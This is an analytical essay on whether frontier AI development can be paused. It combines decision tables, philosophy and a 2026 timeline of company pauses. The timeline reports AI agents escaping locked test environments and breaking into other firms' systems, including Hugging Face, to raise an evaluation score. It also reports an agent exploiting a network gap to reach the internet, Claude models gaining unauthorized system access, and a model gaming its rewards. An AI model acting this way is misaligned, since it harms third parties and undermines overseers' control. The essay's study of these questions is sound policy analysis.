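|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 14% | 45% |
| The careful developer's lead carries a 10% risk, whether or not it pauses | 12% | 14.5% | 22% |
| Racing makes the careful developer less careful, so its lead carries 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| A pause lowers its chance of leading only to 40% | 9% | 11% | 25% |
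| The rival grows more careless when the careful developer pauses (20%) | 9% | 18.5% | 61% |
| The rival takes more care when the pressure eases (10%) | 9% | 9.5% | 8% |
| The new rules cut the risk only to 8% | 9% | 14% | 83% |

The rows about the rival correspond to the dispute between Amodei and Mowshowitz. Amodei believes a careful company pulls its competitors towards better practice, in which case the competitors may get worse when it leaves. If its presence instead makes them hurry, as Mowshowitz believes, they may get better. To justify a pause, the probability of new rules would have to be at least 61% on the first assumption but only 8% on the second, so a strategist without evidence of how rivals respond has little basis for a firm conclusion either way.

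Racing can also make the careful developer less careful. Suppose that, to keep up, it shortens its tests and releases systems it would once have held back, until the risk if it leads reaches 13⅓%. Racing then produces a total risk of 14%, the same as a pause that prompts no rules. If its standards slip any further, pausing is better even when r is zero, although the developer is still safer than its rival. This is because a developer that pauses keeps its old standards for the one case in ten in which it leads anyway. To justify racing, a company therefore has to show that it will still be much more careful than its competitors after years of competing with them, not just that it is more careful now.

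A strategist might object that a company can also win rules by lobbying while it leads the race. If that had a 20% chance of working, the risk from racing would fall to 7.8%, and a pause would need better than a 56% chance of prompting the same rules to be the less risky choice. The decision depends on how much a pause adds to the chance of getting those rules. Nobody knows how much it would add for any real company, and a developer that wants to keep going has a motive to underestimate it.

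### Plans for different amounts of political will

Strategists who can't predict what governments and companies will be willing to do can plan for several possibilities. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) does this for the danger that AI systems will act on goals their developers did not intend. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second among 413 entries for accuracy in forecasting AI in 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

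Greenblatt's plans run from the most political will to the least. Plan A is for a world where governments want a strong international agreement that largely ends the race and allows years of slower development. In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government treats a longer American lead as a top security priority, which allows more time for safety work. Plan C relies on a leading company that is willing to use much of its lead for safety work, without much help from government. Plan D is for a small group of employees at a leading company that doesn't take the danger very seriously in practice. They do what they can with a small share of the company's computing power.

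Each plan calls for different work. Under Plan A, negotiators need ways to check what happens inside foreign data centres. Under Plan D, researchers need precautions undemanding enough for a hurried company to accept. Someone preparing for Plan D takes the race as given but doesn't claim that nobody could end it, since Plan A is on the same list. The danger is that strategists will put nearly all their effort into the plan that suits the present mood and have nothing ready if the mood changes.

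AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the race scenario mentioned earlier, has since tried to fill that gap with *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its Plan A, described as "a recommendation, not a prediction", has the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing of *AI 2040*, explains the mechanism. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the project's estimate) and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of capability together, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They use those systems, under guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

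The scenario assumes a wise American government but requires every other country to behave believably. It treats Chinese agreement as possible because China's leaders would have their own fears about the technology and because, being behind, they would gain from an enforced tie. Alexander defends publishing the plan before anyone in power has asked for it by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change comes only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

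A much more pessimistic commenter on *AI 2040* made a similar argument. The commenter thought that political will for serious restrictions would probably not appear, but that people should prepare mainly for the case in which it does, because that is where the remaining chance of survival lies. The commenter also thought Plan A was too weak, since it would not stop researchers from sharing discoveries with one another. A co-author replied that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the scenario, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

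### Carlsmith's case for preparing to slow down

A 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, sets out the cases for and against slowing AI development. Carlsmith starts from the fact that making AI safe takes time. If developers don't have enough time at some stage, they may build systems that kill or disempower everyone. He argues that anyone who admits such cases are realistic, but refuses ever to hold back, is in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". He therefore wants governments and companies to develop the ability to slow down now, so that they can use it if stronger evidence of danger appears.

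A developer can slow down on its own by dropping out of the race or by doing what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, which means slowing down only as far as its head start allows. If the careful developer in the invented example used part of its head start for safety, cutting its own risk from 5% to 3% while its chance of leading fell from 60% to 55%, the total risk would fall from 9% to 8.4% without any new rules. But a short lead gives little time, and companies that race to gain a lead they can burn later may leave one another with none.

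For that reason Carlsmith gives more attention to developers slowing down together. He sees serious barriers to agreements between countries. He thinks laws within one country would be easier, though he is fairly pessimistic even about those. A law could require a company to satisfy a neutral regulator that its next system is safe before building it, much as aircraft makers must. Companies could still keep their trade secrets and compete.

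As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If the amount needed fell sixfold each year, the project with a tenth would catch up in about fifteen months. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, while AI systems that do research might speed it up. Inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than a group of people improving an algorithm, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out every such group would itself be frightening.

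Another barrier is deciding when development may resume. To judge whether an American system is safe, an international body might have to examine the methods behind it, and American officials would expect any Chinese staff to pass those methods to China. Governments could avoid the problem by agreeing to stop with no plan to resume. Carlsmith thinks that fewer would sign such an agreement and that it would be hard to sustain for decades.

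Carlsmith also lists ways slowing down could do harm even if it worked. An authority strong enough to restrain both the United States and China could abuse its power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments. A badly designed pause could provoke a backlash, or let unused advances pile up and then arrive all at once. Delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that safe superintelligence might have removed.

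The downside of delay can be quantified. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people now alive relative to future generations. Carlsmith expects each further year of delay to meet that threshold for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. By this reasoning, advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety are asking for too much.

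Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries that controlled the chip supply could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. He supports serious work towards this in addition to technical research, though he accepts that the downsides could outweigh the benefits. His argument is a stronger case for caution about pausing than the claim that a pause is untenable. People can work on the problems of chip supply, inspection and approving new systems, and Carlsmith would presumably have to change his mind if they solved them.

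### What people won't do and what they ought to do

A strategist who has accepted that rivals won't slow down may start to feel that nobody can expect them to. The political philosopher David Estlund attacks a general form of this inference in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He accepts for the sake of argument that nobody is required to do what they cannot do, but he denies that people escape a requirement because they won't meet it, or even because they can't bring themselves to. In his sense, a person can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up.

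Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill pleads that he is too selfish to make himself dispose of it properly, though nothing else prevents him. Few people would conclude that Bill may keep dumping. Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill with the same excuse, which grows until it includes all of humanity. Since the excuse fails for Bill, it fails for each of the others too, however long the queue is.

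The heads of the frontier developers could make a similar excuse. Each could order a slower schedule, but might say that the pressure to keep up is too great. If Bill alone stops dumping, the road is cleaner whatever his neighbours do. But in the invented example, a careful developer that stops alone may raise the danger, so its chief executive can say that stopping would do harm, without pleading weakness of will.

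Estlund's argument applies more directly to the developers as a group. They could slow down together, in the sense that each would succeed at its part if it tried, so their unwillingness doesn't show that the group has no duty to do so. He mostly leaves open what individuals owe when the rest of their society won't do its part. It is hard to see, though, how a developer could blame the others in good faith unless it was ready to slow down if the others did too.

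Wiens also challenges Estlund in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, arguing that even on Estlund's own account of ability, failures of motivation can limit what justice demands, at least when the person has made a good-faith effort to overcome them. If that is right, a developer that has publicly offered to slow down alongside its rivals and has supported laws that would bind it has a better excuse than one that has lobbied against such laws.

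Without relying on Wiens, strategists can reply to Estlund that a standard for judging people doesn't settle what to do when people will keep falling short of it. Estlund would agree. He writes that any proposal for an institution is "worthless" if it ignores how people will behave. He observes that some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Others have to take that into account in some practical situations, but the men still have a duty to meet without discriminating.

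Estlund develops the point with an economic scheme devised by Joseph Carens, in which everyone works to earn as much as possible and the government then divides all income equally. If people would slack off under the scheme, the government should not introduce it. It might still be true that people ought to both introduce it and work hard under it. Estlund connects this with the theory of the second best, using the example of steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but not necessarily without it.

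So "the developers ought to slow down together" and "this developer ought not to slow down alone" can both be true. A strategist who accepts the second claim disagrees with Estlund only if they also deny the first. Accepting the first also helps planners know what to do if their circumstances improve. Planners who remember that racing was a second-best choice have a reason to stop when rivals become willing to stop, an opportunity they might miss if they had come to think of racing as simply the right policy.

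### Cooperation that nobody has reason to expect

Planners can make the opposite mistake of relying on cooperation they have no evidence for. Dave Friedman accuses the AI Futures Project of this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. By Friedman's account, the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and their own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman credits them with honesty but objects that people testing a policy cannot assume the political change it depends on.

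The most serious part of the criticism concerns bargaining. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who sets the limits. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms might attract Beijing, but Friedman thinks they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, China's leaders would see it as an attempt to contain them. Better inspection cannot settle this disagreement, because inspectors can check whether a country is keeping an agreement but not whether its next government will want to keep it.

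Friedman also doubts that a president could impose the plan at home, where private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, important parts of the inspection technology have not been started or are behind schedule, yet in the scenario inspectors cover nearly all the world's AI computing power within about three years.

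These objections give good reason to think an agreement is unlikely, as the authors evidently do. Preparing for one can still make sense, depending on how much people stake on it before they have it. If the careful developer in the invented example paused because it saw a 10% chance of new rules, the total risk would rise from 9% to 12.9%. A government that paid engineers to develop inspection methods, and changed nothing else until other governments were ready to negotiate, would risk only the money. A plan that involves cooperation should therefore state what each party would gain from cooperating, what would show that the party sees that gain, and what everyone will do if that party refuses.

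Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, limited inspections and concessions that either side could withdraw. Each step would give some evidence of whether the other government was willing to take the next. But the Cold War powers took decades to build their arms control agreements, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If that date is about right, Friedman's approach might succeed at every step and still finish too late, so governments would have to prepare the larger agreement while still trying out the smaller steps.

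## Testing the claim that AI cannot be slowed: January to December 2026

Governments need to know how hard the AI race would be to slow, whether they prepare a large agreement or try small steps first. They cannot check the statement "AI cannot be stopped", because it doesn't specify who or when and is consistent with almost any news. The first of the four checks is to break such a statement into claims that could prove false, by stating who will not stop, over what period, what they would lose by stopping and what would change their minds.

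In January 2026, for example, a strategist could have written down four predictions:

1. Before the end of the year, no frontier developer will halt training of its most capable models for more than a week unless a government orders it to.
2. Before the end of the year, no developers in different countries will slow down under a binding agreement.
3. A developer that halts for a month will lose at least a tenth of its paying customers.
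4. If the United States offers China a mutual halt with inspections, China will refuse.

The first claim proved false in September, while the second still held in early December. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle the third, and the US government does not appear to have made the offer that would test the fourth. Someone who believed only that AI cannot be stopped might not have noticed by December that one of the four was wrong.

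### What Amodei claimed in January

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called halting AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He gave several reasons, which are different kinds of claims.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The method for building powerful AI is incredibly simple. | Technical | Well-funded teams that know the method keep failing to catch up. |
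| The technology was probably inevitable once people had the transistor. | Behavioural, though it sounds technical | Nothing |
| If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. | Behavioural | A leader stops for six months and no rival reaches its level in that time. |
| If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. | Political | China accepts a mutual halt, and inspectors find no breach. |
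| Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. | Political, with a technical part | In a trial, inspectors find a large training run that its owners tried to hide. |

Only the first claim is mainly about technology. Amodei wrote that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation, but this supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because a simple method can still need a scarce ingredient. The physicists who designed the Hiroshima bomb were so confident in its mechanism that they did not test a complete bomb before it was used, yet enriching the uranium took enormous factories. Governments have since slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling such material and the equipment for making it.

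Amodei relied on the same reasoning when he proposed export controls on chips. He wrote in a footnote that these controls "appear to mostly just work". If they do, governments can slow AI by controlling computing power, at least until better algorithms reduce the need for it, as Carlsmith warned.

The claim about the transistor, which failed this check earlier, is really about people's decisions. Transistors made powerful computers possible, but people still had to decide to spend billions of dollars training AI on those computers.

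The third and fourth claims are about what rivals would do if one company, or every company in the democracies, stopped. Evidence that rivals race while everyone else is racing doesn't confirm either claim.

The passage also claimed less than its most quoted phrase suggests. Amodei proposed export controls and common legal rules, so he treated both the supply of chips and his own company's rivalry with OpenAI as open to change. His firmest assumption was only that nobody could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. He also said that month that he would prefer a slower pace.

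But he gave no figure for where the "slight moderation" he thought possible would become the substantial slowdown he thought impossible. A two-week pause is surely slight, but a law that made every developer wait six months for approval of each new model might not be.

### June: Anthropic's conditions and Washington's orders

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and warned that AI systems might be able to design their own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

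Amodei had seen no way to persuade authoritarian countries, but Favaro and Clark set out what a pause would need. Leading developers in several countries would have to take part, with a way to verify it and agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

They acknowledged that this would be hard because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a developer that cheats might gain the lead. They mentioned the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. But they added that such arrangements had taken decades to build and that "we don't have that long."

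This list comes much closer to passing the first check, because engineers and diplomats can work on each item and outsiders can see whether they have succeeded. The weak point is Anthropic's own part, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast, and nobody can show that the company has failed to follow through until the inspection systems it depends on exist. Readers had some reason to want a firmer commitment, since in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic could, for instance, have named a date by which it would submit one of its own training runs to a trial inspection.

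Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese reading of the proposal, was sceptical and pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. The filing suggests that Chinese negotiators might ask for proof of good faith before anything else, though it doesn't show that Favaro and Clark were wrong about the conditions.

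The American government showed that it could delay a product quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the following week. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Commerce Department then ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone for several weeks, and officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

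Amodei's claim about enforcement was mostly about foreign governments, so these orders do not refute it. They are evidence against the view that nobody can restrain American developers. However, they restricted only who could use a finished model, so a developer could keep training the next one.

### July: Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

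SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026), a blogger, reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The signatories wrote that society might need a way to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter, most of which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, ends by asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools. Amodei signed it in July, asking for work to begin on the enforcement whose absence he had given in January as a reason why nobody could slow AI substantially.

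The signatures show that people at rival companies agreed about the problem. They are weaker evidence that those people would accept the sacrifices needed to solve it, because the statement included no call for any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

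### The pauses, July to October

OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

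Besides the break-in, OpenAI gave as a reason for caution early evidence suggesting that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Nolan reported that OpenAI had pledged in its safety policy to pause development at that level until it could build better controls.

Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its own work after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier part of its reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning pause was probably still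 in effect, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, though Anthropic's was narrower.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this pause ended on 1 October.

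| When | Developer | What stopped | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use online tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Varied; OpenAI restored some work fairly quickly |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be a dangerous hacker | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold |
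| From about the end of July | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and riskier reinforcement learning | Claude's unauthorized access to real systems | Several weeks for the training, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape onto the internet | 11 days |

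Each company paused because of incidents involving its own models and decided for itself when to resume, and the two had no agreed way to check on each other. None of the pauses was therefore a coordinated slowdown of the kind Favaro and Clark had described. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

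The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two stoppages of known length lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, and the first covered only one kind of training. On 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing that pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, according to Axios.

### September to December: antitrust law and Congress

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers to work together on pacing. A week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

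On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

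American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could be seen as doing that. A good motive might not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Companies have much more freedom to ask the government for restrictions, as the signatories did in July.

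Developers could therefore test the claim that "the law won't let us slow down together." On request, the Justice Department will tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, so two developers could draft an agreement and submit it. Private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue if the department approved the agreement, but Congress would at least learn from a refusal what it had to change. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

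A law binding every American developer would largely avoid the problem. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the publication Transformer compared three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would slow development:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
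- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the last directly addresses the pace of development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it the day Transformer wrote about it, those measures would have begun in mid-2028. None of the three would bind China.

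### The race in November

By November, neither leading American developer was holding back for long. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributed most of the speedup to AI help with research. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

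Short pauses matter less when a company has doubled its pace. Anthropic paused much less than all of its work, but even if a company working at double its old pace stopped everything for four weeks, four weeks after restarting it would be where its old pace would have taken it without a pause.

Chinese developers also kept releasing models. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for public download on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max later that month. This is consistent with Amodei's prediction about authoritarian countries but doesn't test it, because he predicted what they would do if the democracies stopped.

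### A softer constraint, or changed conditions?

On one reading of the year, the constraint was weaker in January than Amodei made it sound. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic was saying publicly that it had no need to, so OpenAI had no assurance of a matching pause. OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers. Siddiqui reported that by 11 September, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

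Anthropic had also put safety or security ahead of speed before the July incidents. It disclosed that in February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it overhauled them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Nothing in METR's November estimate suggests that any of this set the company back for long.

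These measures also had commercial benefits, since a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product and customers care about security. They show that Anthropic could tolerate some delay, but not how much it would give up purely for the safety of people who will never pay it.

On the other reading, the constraint was real in January, but conditions changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives who slowed down could then point to the break-in when investors complained, and customers and regulators may have begun to expect more caution. Amodei had allowed for something like this in his January essay, where he wrote that there was "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, depending on stronger evidence of imminent danger.

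This defence has a gap. Evidence of danger makes slowing down more valuable, but Amodei called it untenable because of money, military value, the conduct of rivals and the lack of enforcement, none of which had clearly eased by the summer. If a frightening incident was enough to make pauses possible, then part of the obstacle had been the companies' own unwillingness, which he did not list. His defenders could reply that he was describing the whole field over years, and that he never meant a few weeks' pause when he spoke of a substantial slowdown.

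The reply is fair, and it limits what either side can conclude from 2026. The year's events showed that a frontier developer can stop for days or weeks and stay near the front, but not what would happen if one stopped for six months or if all of them stopped together.

The companies' own records would help distinguish the two readings. Suppose executives forecast in January that a month's pause would cause heavy losses, but the summer's pauses cost very little. The constraint would look weaker than they had thought, unless the records also showed that customers had become more patient after July. OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but a figure for the losses would be more useful. METR has already worked with Anthropic's internal data, so an outside evaluator could compare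 forecast and actual losses without publishing commercial secrets. It could also check whether rivals brought their releases forward when they learned of a pause.

The next pause will also help show which reading is right. If a developer holds back its best model for a month when nothing has gone wrong, that will support the first reading. If developers stop only after break-ins and speed up again once the news fades, the second fits better. In that case, planners should expect that willingness to slow down will appear suddenly and not last long, and should draft agreements beforehand, as Milton Friedman's remark about crises suggests.

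An offer to Beijing would fairly test Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" only if Washington specified what it would stop, for how long and under whose inspection, and set a deadline for an answer. Beijing's reasons for any refusal would also matter, because China might reject one set of terms and accept another.

### The same test for hope

People who think a slowdown is within reach can be as vague as people who think it is impossible. In July, Axios wrote that momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point", without saying what would follow or by when. After Anthropic disclosed its pause, Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the statement "Pacing the Frontier" was a success story. The timing gives that idea little support, since OpenAI began restricting its research before the statement appeared.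 Both companies also explained their pauses mainly by security incidents.

A hopeful strategist could instead predict that by the end of 2027 Congress will pass a law letting a regulator delay a training run, or that by next summer OpenAI and Anthropic will publish the same threshold for pausing. Either prediction could turn out wrong on a known date. *AI 2040* already does something similar by putting a probability on its own plan.

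OpenAI's latest proposal does not yet pass the test. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further. But OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, so nobody can yet say what the proposal would have stopped in 2026.

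Hopeful forecasts of an AI slowdown also need to include its financial cost. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Anyone who predicts that Congress will slow AI must either explain how a slowdown would spare voters' pensions or expect legislators to hold firm while those pensions lose value.

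## Does the planner count its own conduct as a fixed fact?

An outside forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that no frontier developer would halt its most important training that year could only wait to find out whether the prediction was right. But if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the same prediction, he would have been partly forecasting what Anthropic and Google would do and partly deciding what OpenAI would do.

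The second check is whether planners have listed their own decisions among their forecasts. Planners can reasonably take other people's behaviour as given, at least for a while, but if they do the same with their own future behaviour, they have stopped planning that part. Still, people sometimes know they will fail to do something they could do, and philosophers disagree about how much that knowledge should count.

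### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined an editor inviting Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off, though nothing prevents him from doing it, and the book will go unreviewed. If he declines, someone less expert will write an adequate review.

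The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main views of such cases. Actualists think he should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Both sides agree that he could write the review, but they disagree about whether it matters that he won't.

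A developer that races for a lead, planning to use it for safety work later, is in much the same position. The best course might be to get ahead and then slow down, but if the developer would get ahead and keep going, it would only have made the race faster. A possibilist could advise it to take the lead because it could slow down afterwards, while an actualist would advise it to stay out unless it actually would slow down. Actualism therefore gives a reason against racing here, though it may sound like the more convenient view for companies that want to race.

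Each view has awkward results. Possibilists may have to tell people to begin something they will finish disastrously. Actualists seem to let people escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. The encyclopedia's example is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody, yet actualists have to say he should kill one today.

The actualists Jackson and Pargetter tried to soften this by giving two answers. If the professor is choosing only between accepting and declining, he should decline. If he is choosing among whole courses of action, he should accept and write the review, and he will have done nothing wrong if he does. Critics object that this doesn't tell him which answer to follow when he has to reply to the editor.

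Other philosophers focus on what a person can ensure now. In 1978, Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, proposed that, in the sense that matters for morality, someone can do a later act only if they would do it if they now wanted to. If the professor's good intentions today will have no effect next month, he should decline. But if he could give the editor a deposit that he would lose by missing the deadline, and this would make him write the review, he can ensure it gets done and has no excuse for declining.

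This version is the most useful for planners because companies have many ways to bind themselves. A board that fears its successors will give in to investors could authorize an outside body to halt training, or sign a contract with a heavy penalty for continuing past an agreed point. If such a measure would work and the board doesn't take it, the board can't treat the company's future weakness as beyond its control.

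A friend of the professor can advise him to decline, and a government can likewise prepare for a developer it expects to keep racing. It's much stranger for the developer to cite its own racing to the government as a reason.

### The kidnapper's argument

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen explained in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) why it is strange to treat one's own conduct as a fixed fact. He began with an argument about a kidnapping: children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will return the child only for money, so the parents should pay. A police officer or a family friend could decently say this to the parents. When the kidnapper says it, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he ought to be ashamed because he is the one making the second premise true.

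Cohen was arguing against a tax cut. In 1988, the British government lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent, and supporters argued that talented people would work harder at the lower rate, which would benefit the poor. Cohen accepted for the sake of argument that they would work harder. He then imagined the rich making this case directly to the poor. A poor listener could ask why the rich would work less at 60 percent, when they would still be far better off than the listener. Cohen wrote that the rich "cannot treat their own choices as objective data", so they couldn't reply that the lower rate was necessary to help the poor. It was necessary only because they had decided to work less at the higher rate.

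Under Cohen's interpersonal test, an argument for a policy must still justify it when any member of the society puts the argument to any other. The argument fails if some speaker would have to justify their own part in making it true and could not. Cohen noticed that people often avoid having to justify their part by talking about themselves in the third person. For example, British academics who wanted higher pay warned that "academics will go abroad", when many of them meant that they would go themselves.

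Executives who say that "the industry will not slow down" are doing the same thing. In the first person, the claim becomes "we will not slow down, and we don't think our rivals will either", which lets a listener ask why the company won't slow down.

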